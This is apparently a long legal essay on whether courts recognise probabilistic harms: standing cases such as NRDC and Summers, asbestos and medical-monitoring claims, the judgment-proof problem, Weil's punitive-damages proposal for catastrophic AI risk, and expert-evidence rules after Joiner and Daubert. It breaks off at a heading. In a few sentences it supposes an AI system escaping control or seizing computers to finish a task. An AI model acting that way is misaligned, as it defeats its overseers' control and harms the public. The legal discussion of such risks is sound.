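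Kavanaugh wanted judges to read "substantial" very strictly but gave no number for it. He also refused to add the members' risks together, because in his view 130,000 remote claims are no better than one. He wrote that Public Citizen would already have lost under the Supreme Court's precedents alone, but that the D.C. Circuit's earlier rulings, including *NRDC*, required him to let it submit more evidence.

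By its own account, Public Citizen had a stronger case than NRDC. If "several hundred" means 300 injuries a year in a population of 300 million, each person's added risk is 1 in a million per year, or about 1 in 20,000 over 50 years of travelling by car. That is more than six times the highest lifetime risk in *NRDC*, and it implies that six or seven of Public Citizen's members would be injured.

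The group's supporting evidence ran to more than 200 pages and cost over $50,000, according to *Substance or Illusion* (2009) by Amanda Leiter, a law professor who had worked on NRDC's brief. The group still lost in 2008. Winters explains that the judges rejected its methods of measuring the added risk, rather than finding the risk too small. For instance, its statistician had compared the agency's rule with a system that worked on replacement tyres, but not with another of the group's proposals, publishing a list of compatible tyres.

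NRDC had avoided this problem because the EPA's own expert supported a lifetime risk estimate, much as California's own estimates later helped the fuel producers in *Diamond*.

### Counting members after Summers

In *Summers v. Earth Island Institute* (2009), the Supreme Court held that an organisation can't establish standing by showing that some of its members will probably be harmed. The Forest Service had stopped giving the public notice and a chance to comment before it approved small sales of fire-damaged timber. Environmental groups sued, including the Sierra Club, which had more than 700,000 members. Justice Scalia, writing for five justices, held that the groups had to identify a member whom a particular sale would affect, even if so many members used so many forests that a sale would probably affect somebody.

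Justice Breyer, writing for the four dissenters, would have asked whether some members faced a realistic threat of harm. The Forest Service planned thousands of these projects, and he thought it unreasonable to demand the name of a forest in advance. He compared the threat to snow in New England, which is virtually certain to fall each winter even though nobody can list the towns it will fall on.

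Breyer seems right about the probabilities, but the majority's rule may weaken *NRDC* less than it first appears to. Scalia accepted that a group need not name anyone if the challenged policy affects all its members, and a thinner ozone layer exposes everyone to more radiation. A duty to name the victims would also rule out a claim like NRDC's permanently, because nobody will ever know which skin cancers came from the 2005 methyl bromide rule. A hiker, by contrast, can wait for the Forest Service to announce a timber sale and then sue over it. Still, an organisation now takes a risk if it relies on the inference that two to four unknown members will fall ill. A lawyer would do better to argue that each member's own risk is substantial.

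The D.C. Circuit kept its approach after *Summers*. A 2014 opinion quoted *NRDC* on the need for a "substantial probability" of injury, according to the list of citations in Go Syfert's *Nat Resrc Def Cncl v. EPA*. In 2015, according to a summary by Midpage, a legal research service, the court applied the two-part test to consumers who feared that new inspection rules would put more contaminated chicken on sale, and ruled against them. *Summers* gave the court little reason to drop the test, because the test already covers the risk to individual members. *Clapper* also gave it little reason, because that decision left room for standing based on a "substantial risk".

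### Whether severity can make up for low probability

The two-part test does not include the severity of the harm, although Kavanaugh took it from *Mountain States*, the wildfire case, where severity was central. People who lived near or used a national forest objected that the government's decision to restrict logging there had made a catastrophic fire more likely. The D.C. Circuit let them sue because even a small probability of such a drastic harm was enough.

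The Second Circuit took a similar view in *Baur v. Veneman* (2003). The Department of Agriculture allowed the sale of meat from cattle that had been too sick to stand, provided they passed inspection. Michael Baur, who ate meat, feared catching the fatal human form of mad cow disease. When the court ruled, nobody had yet found the disease in American cattle, though officials announced the first case later that month. The court let Baur sue without requiring him to quantify the risk. According to Winters, it helped Baur that harm from unsafe food is by its nature a matter of probability and that Congress had passed the food safety laws to protect consumers from this type of injury.

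The judges in *Baur* came closer than those in *NRDC* to accepting a probability derived from argument, because they let Baur reason from how mad cow disease spreads to an event that had not occurred in the United States. But the disease had already killed people in Britain, so there was already evidence for the mechanism.

In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), five Supreme Court justices let the state challenge the EPA's refusal to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote for the majority that "the risk of catastrophic harm, though remote, is nevertheless real." Standing did not rest on that remote risk alone, which matters to anyone who wants to cite the sentence about other catastrophes. Just before that sentence, Stevens had concluded that rising seas, up 10 to 20 centimetres in the twentieth century, were already harming Massachusetts, which owned much of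 its coastline. The majority also said that states deserve "special solicitude" when they sue. Leiter therefore doubts that the decision would help an individual whose only injury is a widely shared future risk.

If severity could make up for any degree of improbability, people could sue over anything terrible enough. Judge Rosemary Pooler made this objection in her dissent in *Baur*, saying that any citizen might as well sue NASA for doing too little to stop meteorites from hitting the Earth. Philosophers call the general problem Pascal's mugging, in which any claim, however improbable, could compel action if the claimed stakes were large enough.

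Leiter thinks ignoring severity is the worse mistake. She points out that a one-in-a-million chance of winning $1 million is worth $1, while the same chance of winning $1 billion is worth $1,000, so we can tell little from the probability alone about what a person has at stake. The Supreme Court has heard cases brought by people who stood to lose $1.50 to a poll tax. US agencies typically value preventing one death at $10 million or more, so avoiding even a one-in-a-million risk of death is worth about $10.

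Her argument works well for ordinary health risks, but it doesn't solve Pooler's problem. If the feared event is the end of humanity, there is no agreed limit on the loss, so the product of probability and loss can be enormous however small the probability. Courts haven't had to settle this, because the plaintiffs who won with unlikely disasters were worried about things that do happen, such as forest fires and train derailments. In *Sierra Club v. United States Department of Transportation* (2025), the D.C. Circuit reviewed a rule that let railways carry liquefied natural gas in tank cars. The regulator considered a serious accident improbable, but the court found that the challengers had standing and that the regulator should have studied the environmental danger more fully, according to Midpage's *Sierra Club v. DOT*. A plaintiff who says that an AI system will escape control is alleging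 a severe harm, but she must also persuade the judge that the mechanism is real.

### A harm that falls on everyone

An older objection to lawsuits over very large harms is that an injury shared by everyone is not particular to anyone. Scalia argued this in a 1983 essay, before he joined the Supreme Court. As Leiter recounts, he thought that courts exist to protect individuals and minorities from the majority, so a person who suffers no more than everyone else should take her complaint to elected officials. In *Public Citizen*, Judge David Sentelle applied the idea to risk, doubting that an organisation should be able to sue over an increase in risk that its members share equally with the general public.

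The main reply comes from *FEC v. Akins* (1998), in which voters wanted the Federal Election Commission to enforce disclosure rules against a lobbying group. Almost any voter could have made the same complaint. Six justices held that the voters could sue because being denied information that would help them vote was a concrete harm, however many people shared it. The Court denies standing when a harm is abstract as well as widely shared, such as harm to the public's interest in seeing the government obey the law.

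Even Scalia, who dissented in *Akins*, accepted that the victims of a mass accident each have their own injury, since one burns a leg and another an arm. Kavanaugh drew on both the *Akins* majority and Scalia's dissent when he held that injuries in car crashes are personal to the people in them. In *Massachusetts v. EPA*, the majority repeated a warning from a 1973 case that if courts denied standing to injured people because many others were also injured, nobody could challenge the most damaging and widespread government actions.

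This reply should also cover a catastrophe that kills everybody, because each person would lose her own life. But it works only if the injury is the death itself. Some plaintiffs would rather call the risk the injury, because they are exposed to it now and need not prove that the death is imminent. Kavanaugh rejected that argument. He considered a risk abstract, and he said that everyone in the population bears the same risk, so it is not personal to anyone. In *Baur*, however, the Second Circuit said that exposure to a serious enough risk of illness could be the injury, and that only the exposure had to be imminent. A plaintiff in Washington therefore has to rely on a harm that is personal but may be too far off, while one in New York can also rely on the risk she already faces.

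### Whether the numbers help

Numbers let judges compare one risk with another. *Further Developments in the D.C. Circuit's Article III Standing Analysis*, by Sturkie and Logan, describes how trial judges in Washington used the August ruling to do this. One judge allowed a challenge to drilling beneath a national preserve because the yearly risk of fire, about 1 in 10,000, was higher than the cancer risk in *NRDC*. Another accepted a risk of between 0.7 and 8.9 per cent that genetically engineered grass would take hold near a test plot. Numbers also make mistakes easier to find. Because the *NRDC* judges had published their arithmetic in March, the parties could tell them what was wrong with it, which is harder when a court simply calls a risk speculative.

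Critics reply that the precision is false. Leiter argues that a single figure for methyl bromide mixes how much of the pesticide the rule allows with the unrelated question of how uncertain each step is between the farm and the tumour. A large action with doubtful effects can have the same number as a small action with well-understood ones. The rule also covered only one year, and an agency that grants a similar exemption every year may never create a "substantial" risk in any one year, even if the whole policy does. Because the threshold is supposed to come from the Constitution, Congress cannot lower it for people it wants to protect. Winters adds that in *Public Citizen* the judges agreed that the effect of the 20-minute delay was hard to quantify, and then rejected the group's estimate as unreliable.

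Later commentary on *NRDC* gives the critics some support. Although the court showed its calculation to several decimal places, two specialists, Sturkie and Logan, misreport the annual risk of 1 in 21 million as a lifetime risk. They conclude that the court left a wide gap between that risk, which was too small for standing, and the lifetime risk of 1 in 200,000, which was enough. Most of the gap exists only because they compare an annual figure with a lifetime one.

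Courts also differ on how large a risk must be. The 33 per cent chance of identity theft in *Beck*, the laptop case, was too low, yet it is more than 40,000 times the EPA's figure in *NRDC*, about 0.0008 per cent, which was high enough. Cancer is worse than identity theft, but a better explanation for so large a gap is that judges care a great deal about where a number comes from. Someone who put her chance of dying in an AI catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 would be claiming a risk 129 times as large as the EPA's figure. But she would probably be asking the judge to trust a forecaster, whereas NRDC could point to a model that both sides used.

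## Metro-North v. Buckley (1997): whether added risk is itself a legal wrong

A plaintiff who has standing can still lose if the defendant has done her no legal wrong, and judges often refuse to treat a risk as a legal wrong, even when it is large and well measured. Michael Buckley's employer admitted negligently exposing him to asbestos. His experts put his added risk of death at 1 per cent or more, over a thousand times the cancer risk that later gave the plaintiffs standing in *NRDC*. But he was healthy, and the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against him in *Metro-North Commuter Railroad Co. v. Buckley* (1997).

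Buckley was a pipefitter for Metro-North. For three years from 1985, he spent about an hour of each working day stripping insulation containing asbestos from pipes in the steam tunnels of Grand Central Terminal. He and his colleagues came out so white with dust that people called them "the snowmen of Grand Central". Metro-North knew about the hazard by 1986 but did not tell them until an asbestos awareness class in 1987.

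After allowing for Buckley's 15 years of smoking, one expert put his added risk of death from cancer or another asbestos disease at 1 to 5 per cent, and another at 1 to 3 per cent. His check-ups had found no disease. He wanted compensation for his fear of cancer and for the cost of future check-ups. His lawsuit was a test case for as many as 140 other workers.

Buckley sued under the Federal Employers' Liability Act, a 1908 statute that makes railways pay for an "injury" their negligence causes. The justices decide what counts as an injury largely by looking to the common law, the rules judges have built up case by case. The decision directly governs only claims by railway workers, but state courts in Georgia, Texas and Alabama have relied on it in applying their own law, according to *Norfolk v. Ayers*, a U.S. Department of Justice brief in a later asbestos case.

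### Why the Court refused

Under an earlier decision, a railway worker could recover for distress alone only if his employer's negligence had caused a "physical impact" or put him in immediate danger of one. The appeals court thought that months of breathing asbestos dust and being covered in it amounted to an impact. Justice Breyer, writing for seven members of the U.S. Supreme Court, disagreed because the cases behind the rule involved car crashes, gas explosions and similar accidents, where the contact hurt people at once or nearly did.

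Breyer also doubted that juries could sort serious fears from trivial ones. They would have to decide whether a man was really distressed because his chance of dying of cancer had risen from, say, 23 to 28 per cent. Buckley's evidence was mixed, since he had kept smoking and had kept working with insulation when he could have transferred. About 21 million Americans had been exposed to asbestos at work, and if they could all claim now, there might be less money for those who later fell ill. Breyer admitted he did not know how large these problems would be.

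Buckley claimed $950 a year for 36 years of check-ups, or $34,200. Breyer compared this with the settlements a group of asbestos manufacturers had paid to people already injured, which averaged about $12,500. He also pointed out that insurance or an employer might pay for the tests anyway, in which case a lump sum would be a windfall. Several state courts that allowed such claims had preferred a court-supervised fund that pays for tests as people have them. The Court therefore rejected a lump sum but left open whether a narrower remedy might be acceptable.

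Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, joined by Justice Stevens, agreed that Buckley had not proved serious distress, but she would have let him recover the cost of monitoring. In her view the expense was itself the injury, because he now needed tests that he would not otherwise have needed. She adopted a test from another federal appeals court, under which a healthy person must prove four things with expert evidence:

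1. The defendant's negligence significantly exposed him to a proven hazardous substance.
2. The exposure significantly increased his risk of a serious disease that takes time to appear.
3. A reasonable doctor would therefore prescribe different tests from those an unexposed person needs.
4. Tests exist that make early detection possible and useful.

An employer could avoid such claims by offering the tests itself. Safety rules already required employers to offer them to workers exposed to enough asbestos, and Buckley's lawyer said Metro-North had escaped the requirement only because it never properly measured the asbestos in the tunnels.

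Breyer wrote the opinion in *Buckley*, yet he later dissented in *Clapper* and *Summers*, where he wanted to hear plaintiffs whose injuries were only probable. Those plaintiffs were asking the government to change its conduct, while Buckley wanted money from employers who would also have to compensate the sick.

### Risk, fear and monitoring

A healthy person can seek damages for the added risk of a disease, the fear that risk causes, or the cost of monitoring for the disease. Judges are least willing to award damages for the risk itself. In *Ayers v. Township of Jackson* (1987), a New Jersey Supreme Court case, a town's landfill had leaked toxic chemicals into wells. The case had 339 plaintiffs, according to ELR's digest of the ruling, *Ayers v. Jackson, Township of* (1987). Their expert could not say how much their risk of cancer had increased, and the court refused to compensate them for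 an "unquantified" risk.

That word suggested that measuring the risk might have helped. But the New Jersey Supreme Court (1989) returned to the question in *Mauro v. Raymark Industries*, brought by a man whose lungs already showed the effects of asbestos, and held that he could recover for a future cancer only if he would probably get it. Under this rule, a plaintiff with a 5 per cent risk of cancer recovers nothing for that risk, even if it has been measured rather than guessed.

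The law on fear has a more complicated history. In *Potter v. Firestone Tire & Rubber Co* (1993), a tyre company had dumped toxic waste near the plaintiffs' homes, at a landfill that prohibited it. The residents discovered in 1984 that their wells were contaminated (Newell, *The Potter Standard*, 1996). The California Supreme Court held that, to be compensated for fear of cancer, a person with no physical injury must usually show, with reliable scientific support, that she is more likely than not to get the disease. It made an exception for cases where the defendant's misconduct was egregious. Justice Ronald George objected that victims of ordinary negligence also deserved compensation for a reasonable fear.

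The California rule makes more sense as a way to limit the number of claimants than as a test of whether fear is reasonable. Someone with a 40 per cent chance of cancer has good reason to be frightened, but she gets nothing for that fear unless the polluter behaved especially badly.

The result is different when the plaintiff is already ill. In *Norfolk & Western Railway Co. v. Ayers* (2003), a U.S. Supreme Court case unrelated to the New Jersey one, six former railway workers had asbestosis, a noncancerous scarring of the lungs. Experts on both sides put their chance of dying from mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes, at about one in ten. Five justices held that the workers could recover for a "genuine and serious" fear of cancer, even though cancer was unlikely. They cited old cases in which people bitten by dogs had recovered for fear of rabies.

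The jury had awarded each man between $770,000 and $1.2 million, but the trial judge had told it to award nothing for the added risk of cancer. If one of the men did get cancer, most courts would let him sue again under the separate disease rule. The majority thought its approach would limit liability because few people exposed to asbestos develop asbestosis.

Courts have been most open to claims for medical monitoring. In the New Jersey case, the jury awarded $8,204,500 for it. An appeals court cancelled the award because it could not say that the town had made cancer sufficiently probable, but the New Jersey Supreme Court restored it. The court in *Potter* also allowed monitoring costs without a physical injury. A doctor can say whether a patient needs a test today, so the jury does not have to decide whether she will get cancer. For a similar reason, the farmers in *Monsanto* could establish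 standing through the cost of testing their crops.

### What a 3 per cent chance is worth

Suppose an exposure gives someone a 3 per cent chance of a disease that would cost her $2 million in medical bills, lost earnings and suffering. Her expected loss is 0.03 × $2,000,000, or $60,000. Under the usual rule, she gets nothing now and the full $2 million if the disease appears.

This is less harsh than it looks, because waiting to pay gives the money to the people who fall ill. If the company exposed 1,000 people in the same way, about 30 of them will get the disease. Paying everyone $60,000 now would cost the company $60 million, and so would paying the 30 victims $2 million each later (ignoring interest). But if the company paid everyone in advance, 970 people would receive $60,000 for a disease they never get, and each of the 30 victims would be $1.94 million short.

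But waiting works only if the victims can later prove what made them ill. In Breyer's illustration, a cancer risk rises from 23 to 28 per cent. Of every 28 exposed people who die of cancer, only five die because of the exposure. With no other evidence, none of the 28 families can show that the exposure was more likely than not the cause. (Some courts ask for a doubling of the risk, which here would mean 46 per cent.) The company might therefore pay nothing, either before or after the deaths. Mesothelioma victims are in a better position, because asbestos is the disease's only established cause.

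Courts do award damages for a reduced chance of survival in some medical cases, which lawyers call recovery for loss of chance. In *Herskovits v. Group Health Cooperative* (1983), a late diagnosis had cut a lung cancer patient's chance of surviving five years from 39 to 25 per cent. He would probably have died even with a timely diagnosis, so the ordinary rule gave his family nothing, however careless the doctors had been. Washington's Supreme Court let the claim go ahead. In *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum* (2008), a Massachusetts case, the patient had a 37.5 per cent chance of survival when his doctor failed to diagnose his stomach cancer. The jury valued the full loss at $875,000, and the family recovered 37.5 per cent of that, $328,125, for the lost chance.

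These patients had already died, whereas Buckley was still well. Their doctors had also taken on a duty to improve their odds, and the survival figures came from large numbers of earlier patients. The Massachusetts court limited its ruling to medical malpractice and did not decide how to treat cases where the harm had not yet occurred.

Illinois went further in *Dillon v. Evanston Hospital* (2002), where the state's Supreme Court let a woman with a piece of catheter lodged in her heart recover damages for future complications, even though they were unlikely. In 2020 the same court rejected a suit by Chicago residents who wanted medical monitoring after possible exposure to lead from the city's water pipes. Illinois courts can evidently put a value on a small risk, but they require a present injury first.

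### Where the states stand

The table shows how some states treat a healthy person's claim for monitoring.

| State | Position | Decision or statute |
|---|---|---|
| New Jersey | Allows it | *Ayers v. Jackson Township* (1987) |
| Arizona | Allows it in nuisance cases | *Burns v. Jaquays Mining* (1987) |
| California | Allows it | *Potter v. Firestone* (1993) |
| West Virginia | Allows it | *Bower v. Westinghouse* (1999) |
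| Missouri | Allows it | *Meyer v. Fluor* (2007) |
| Vermont | Allows it | Statute (2022) |
| Michigan | Refuses | *Henry v. Dow Chemical* (2005) |
| Oregon | Refuses | *Lowe v. Philip Morris* (2008) |
| Illinois | Refuses | *Berry v. City of Chicago* (2020) |
| New Hampshire | Refuses | *Brown v. Saint-Gobain* (2023) |
| Delaware | Refuses | *Baker v. Croda* (2023) |
| Colorado | Appeals court refuses | *Smith v. Terumo* (2025) |
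| Georgia | Undecided | *Bio-Lab v. Tartt* (2026) |

Jenner & Block's *Vermont Joins Growing Number of States Allowing Medical Monitoring* lists Vermont, ten other states and the District of Columbia as allowing medical monitoring claims. Vermont's legislature created the right by statute, whereas courts created it in the other jurisdictions. Such lists vary by author. Bexis (2023), who writes for a blog run by defence lawyers, counts Arizona as allowing medical monitoring only in nuisance claims and calls Alaska's law unclear.

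The recent trend has been against these claims. In *Brown*, people who lived near a factory in Merrimack, New Hampshire, said it had exposed them to PFOA, a long-lasting industrial chemical. The state's Supreme Court held that an increased risk of disease is not a legal injury. It explained that the possibility of injury can make an act negligent without giving anyone a right to sue (quoted in MG+M's *Risk of Injury is Not an Injury*, 2023). The judges also noted that lawmakers disagreed on the subject. Insurance Journal (2023) reports that the legislature passed a bill allowing monitoring claims in 2020, but the governor vetoed it.

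Edward Smith lived near a plant that sterilises medical equipment with ethylene oxide, a gas known to cause cancer. He sued to make the company pay for tests for himself and his neighbours, excluding anyone who already had a related cancer. In October 2025, the Colorado Court of Appeals held in *Smith v. Terumo BCT, Inc* (2025) that he lacked standing because an increased risk of illness is not an injury. The court added that the cost of tests could be part of his damages only if he already had an injury. Yeary (2025), another defence lawyer, counts Colorado as the fifth state in a row to reject such claims on appeal.

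That August, the federal appeals court that covers West Virginia had reached a different answer about the same gas. A woman sought the cost of medical monitoring she needed now, and the court held that her exposure to ethylene oxide was a present injury, enough for standing under Article III (Lowenstein Sandler, *4th Circuit Holds Exposure to Contaminants Is a Sufficient Injury*). Because she was claiming a present cost, *TransUnion*'s bar on damages for risk alone did not necessarily bar her claim. The federal court was more open to this kind of claim than the state court, although claims are often easier to bring in state court.

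Georgia's Supreme Court left the medical monitoring question open in August 2026. A fire at a Bio-Lab chemical plant in 2024 allegedly released a toxic plume, and officials ordered more than 17,000 people to evacuate. Alston & Bird's *Georgia Supreme Court Leaves Medical Monitoring Question Open* (2026) explains that the justices said a lower court must first decide whether the plaintiffs had any legally recognised injury. A sufficiently "imminent and substantial" threat or an invasion of property rights might qualify at the start of a case. Mealey's *Ga. High Court Clarifies Equitable Relief Without Opining On Medical Monitoring* (2026) reports that the absence of a physical injury does not by itself rule out a court order.

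Monitoring claims can also let people sue together when their injuries differ too much for an ordinary class action. In autumn 2026, a federal judge in Indiana let minors who alleged lead exposure proceed as a class seeking monitoring, but not as one seeking damages for personal injury, as Law360's *DuPont Lead Exposure Plaintiffs Get One Class Certified* reports.

Opponents of these claims worry most about how many people could sue. The Illinois court said that requiring a present injury "reduces the threat of unlimited and unpredictable liability", in a passage quoted by the Washington Legal Foundation (2023), which supports business defendants. The American Tort Reform Association's *Smith Jr. v. Terumo BCT, Inc* (2025) warned the Colorado judges of unlimited litigation by uninjured people. Almost everyone has had some contact with a carcinogen, and a company that pays for millions of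 healthy people's tests may have less money left to compensate people who are sick.

Missouri's Supreme Court gave the best short answer to the opponents in *Meyer*, reasoning that monitoring is meant to find a disease early, so it makes little sense to require people to show an injury first. The Colorado Court of Appeals quoted this reasoning but declined to follow it. Ginsburg's test also excludes most of the people the opponents worry about, because someone with an ordinary exposure to car exhaust or tobacco smoke would struggle to show negligence, a significant increase in risk and a need for special tests. A supervised fund deals with the windfall problem. The case for monitoring therefore seems stronger than the case for paying people for fear or for the risk itself.

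Ginsburg's conditions would help few people who fear an AI catastrophe. The first is a "proven" hazard, which a plaintiff can hardly show by reasoning about systems that nobody has built. The fourth is a useful test, but no test that one person could take would give early warning of a worldwide disaster.

### When nobody is left to sue or to pay

A court that tells a healthy plaintiff to wait assumes that she can return if the harm occurs, and that the defendant will then be able to pay. The second assumption has already proved unreliable in asbestos cases, because disease usually appears 20 to 40 years after exposure, according to *Norfolk & Western*, and many companies do not last that long. Johns-Manville, the largest American asbestos manufacturer, filed for bankruptcy in 1982, and the trust that took over its asbestos debts has for years paid only a small fraction of each claim's value.

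A large enough disaster would bankrupt almost any company, and a company can't lose more than it has. Suppose a company worth $100 billion releases a product with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company's expected liability is only $100 million. A safety measure that cost $1 billion and halved the risk would save the public $5 billion in expected damage but save the company only $50 million in expected liability, so a company that cared only about liability would not buy it. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, after an article by Steven Shavell (1986). Insurance would help only up to the amount insurers could pay.

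If the disaster kills everyone, the expected liability is zero. The company's managers would die too, which gives them a reason to be careful. But they may weigh their own lives against the profits and still take a risk that the other eight billion people would refuse.

### Weil's proposal

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposed a way to impose this missing liability before a disaster happens. He calls a risk uninsurable if the harm would be too large for anyone to compensate. An AI system may cause a smaller accident that shows its developer was also running such a risk. The victims can sue in the ordinary way, and Weil wants the court to add punitive damages that reflect the larger disaster that might have happened.

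For example, suppose that when a company releases a model, it has a 1 in 10 chance of causing a $10 million accident and a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster. The expected damage from the disaster is $1 billion. No court could collect that after the disaster, so it would have to collect it through the smaller accidents. Since these happen only one time in ten, each would need to carry $10 billion in punitive damages. The developer would then face the full expected cost when deciding whether to release the model. (These figures are invented, and they assume that the company could pay.)

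Courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct. Weil argues that they must be available even without malice or recklessness, because a developer can impose an enormous risk while behaving no worse than its competitors. He would also make developers of dangerous systems strictly liable (liable without proof of negligence) and require them to carry insurance. He would concentrate punitive awards on accidents whose prevention would also make a disaster less likely. An accident in which a system seized control of computers to finish a task might qualify, but bad tax advice from a chatbot would not.

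Weil's idea fits the asbestos cases better than it first seems to. Nobody could sue over risk alone, as Buckley tried to do. Someone already injured would have to sue, and the court would then take account of a worse harm that had not happened, as it did for the workers with asbestosis. But those workers recovered for their own fear, while Weil's awards would charge the company for a risk to everybody.

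That difference creates a constitutional problem. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) the Supreme Court said that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the compensation, and in the example above they are a thousand times the compensation. *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) forbids juries to punish a defendant for harm to people outside the case. Weil's supporters could cite *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), where the Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on top of $19,000 in compensation, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more harm, but that harm would have fallen mainly on the other party to the lawsuit. These constitutional limits would still apply if a legislature removed the requirement of malice.

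The scheme also faces practical objections. A $10 billion award could bankrupt a young company, so the judgment-proof problem would return at a smaller scale. Compulsory insurance is the natural remedy, but some states, including California and New York, don't let companies insure against punitive damages. Developers receive only part of their products' benefit to the public, so making them pay for all of the risk might stop some worthwhile work or move it abroad. Finally, the scheme depends on smaller accidents reaching court first, which wouldn't happen if a dangerous system behaved well until it could do irreversible damage.

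The jury would also have to estimate the chance of disaster. If it thought 1 in 1 million more realistic than 1 in 10,000, the punitive award in the example would fall from $10 billion to $100 million. The accident would provide some evidence by showing how the system fails in practice. But inferring the chance of a worldwide disaster from that accident would depend mostly on expert argument, and a judge would have to decide whether the jury could hear that argument.

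## General Electric v. Joiner (1997): when an expert's inference may be heard

A judge deciding whether a jury could hear such an argument would probably start with the U.S. Supreme Court's *General Electric Co. v. Joiner* (1997). In that case, an electrician blamed his lung cancer on the oil in his employer's transformers, and his experts relied on studies of mice and factory workers.

Robert Joiner began working for the city of Thomasville, Georgia, in 1973. When he repaired transformers, he often had to put his hands and arms into the oil that cooled them, and it sometimes splashed into his eyes and mouth. In 1983 the city found that some of the oil contained polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs), hazardous chemicals that Congress had banned, with a few exceptions, in 1978. In 1991 Joiner learned that he had cancer. He had smoked for about eight years, both his parents had smoked, and his family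 had a history of lung cancer. He sued Monsanto, which had made PCBs, and two companies that had made transformers and the fluid in them. He argued that the PCBs had "promoted" his cancer, and that without them it would have developed many years later or never.

In the animal studies, infant mice had developed lung tumours after scientists injected them with massive, concentrated doses of PCBs. Joiner was an adult, his exposure was far smaller, and he had a different type of tumour. No study had found that PCBs caused cancer in adult mice, and one of his experts admitted that no study had found that they caused cancer in any other species.

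The experts also cited four studies of people. Workers at an Italian factory had died of lung cancer more often than expected, but the researchers saw no grounds for blaming their exposure at work. Lung cancer deaths were also somewhat high at Monsanto's PCB plant, but the increase was not statistically significant, meaning that chance could easily explain it. A study of Norwegian cable workers found a significant increase, but those workers had handled mineral oil and the study never mentioned PCBs. The fourth study found a significant increase among people in Japan who had ingested PCBs, but they had also eaten toxic rice oil and been exposed to many other possible carcinogens.

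The trial judge excluded the experts and dismissed the case. An appeals court reinstated it after reviewing her decision more strictly than usual, because it thought the federal rules of evidence favoured admitting expert testimony. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, holding that an appeals court should overturn such a ruling only if the trial judge abused her discretion. Eight of the nine justices also found that this judge had not abused hers.

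### The gap between data and opinion

Joiner's lawyers relied on a sentence in *Daubert* (1993) that told judges to assess an expert's method, not the conclusions. Chief Justice William Rehnquist replied that method and conclusions are not entirely separate. Experts often extrapolate from data, he wrote, but a judge need not admit an opinion connected to the data only by the expert's own assertion (*ipse dixit*). The judge may find "too great an analytical gap between the data and the opinion proffered".

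An expert relying on the mouse studies had to extrapolate to Joiner from infants to adults, from huge doses to small ones, from injections to splashes, and from one kind of tumour to another. Evidence might have supported each step, such as a study that found tumours at lower doses. Joiner's lawyers offered none and instead defended the use of animal studies in general, which was not the issue. Under *Joiner*, then, experts may extrapolate, but a judge may insist on a reason for each step beyond the expert's reputation. The Court gave no way to measure the gap between the data and an expert's conclusion.

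Justice Stevens, who dissented on this part, objected that the trial judge had examined the studies one at a time. Joiner's experts had weighed all the evidence together, without claiming that any single study was enough. The EPA uses the same method to assess risks, and the defendants' own experts had used it too.

Stevens had a good statistical point, because studies that are inconclusive individually can be significant together. Suppose four independent studies each find extra cancers, and each result would have a 10 per cent chance of arising if PCBs were harmless. None is significant by the usual 5 per cent test, but Fisher's method, a standard way of combining them, gives a probability of just under 2 per cent. But this works only if the studies test the same thing, and the Norwegian one apparently had nothing to do with PCBs. The majority also said the studies were insufficient even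 in combination, though it did not explain how it had combined them.

Stevens added that the Court had not said it would be wrong to admit Joiner's experts. Two trial judges could therefore reach opposite decisions about the same testimony, and an appeals court could uphold both. Whether an expert's unusual forecast is admitted depends heavily on which judge hears the case.

### The checks, from Daubert to Engilis

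Before 1993 many federal courts admitted a scientific technique only if the relevant experts generally accepted it. In *Daubert*, a case about a drug for morning sickness, the Supreme Court replaced this rule with a broader inquiry. A judge may consider:

1. whether anyone can test the theory, and has tested it;
2. whether other scientists have reviewed it and a journal has published it;
3. how often the technique gives wrong answers;
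4. whether there are standards for applying it;
5. whether the relevant scientists generally accept it.

The Court did not intend this as a checklist, and some of the factors make little sense for experts who work mainly from experience. In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), a minivan's tyre blew out and a passenger died. An expert inspected the tyre by eye and touch and concluded that it was defective, because he found too few signs that the owner had driven on it underinflated. He could not say whether it had done 10,000 miles or 50,000. The Supreme Court held that judges must screen all experts, using whichever factors suit the field, and that an expert must be as rigorous in court as in ordinary professional work. It upheld the decision to exclude his testimony.

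The federal judiciary's rule-makers wrote these requirements into Rule 702 in 2000, but many judges still left it to juries to weigh gaps in an expert's data. *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* (2024), by the rules committee's reporter, describes how the committee tried to correct this. The side offering an expert must now show that the testimony "more likely than not" meets every requirement. The opinion must also reflect a reliable application of the method, so that experts do not claim more than their methods support. The committee considered an explicit ban on overstatement but dropped it, partly because members feared arguments over single words such as "definitely".

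An expert may still testify that a disaster has only a 1 per cent chance of happening, as long as her way of reaching that figure is probably reliable.

The Ninth Circuit explained the stricter reading in *Engilis v. Monsanto Company* (2025), an opinion by Judge Morgan Christen. Peter Engilis had sprayed Roundup, a weedkiller, at his homes in Florida for 25 years and developed a form of leukaemia. His expert, a cancer specialist, listed the possible causes and ruled them out until only Roundup was left. He ruled out obesity because a fact sheet from the lawsuit listed Engilis as "negative" for it. In court, Monsanto's lawyer showed him medical records that put Engilis's body mass index at about 33, above the obesity threshold of 30. The expert then said that obesity does not cause this cancer, citing his 34 years of practice and an article he had found on Google the night before.

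The trial judge excluded him, and the appeals court agreed. Christen wrote that there is no presumption in favour of admitting experts, although the Ninth Circuit had earlier written of a "liberal thrust" towards admitting them. The appeals court applied the older version of Rule 702 because the trial judge had ruled two weeks before the 2023 amendment took effect, but Christen noted that the new version would have led to the same result.

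Two of her remarks matter for people who have little evidence. The first is that experience may carry more weight when a disease is rare and little research exists, though the doctors who succeeded by relying on experience in an earlier case had also used the few studies available. The second is that an expert does not have to eliminate every other cause. Engilis's doctor might have been in a stronger position if he had admitted that he could not rule out obesity, instead of ruling it out without a good reason.

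### Doubling the risk

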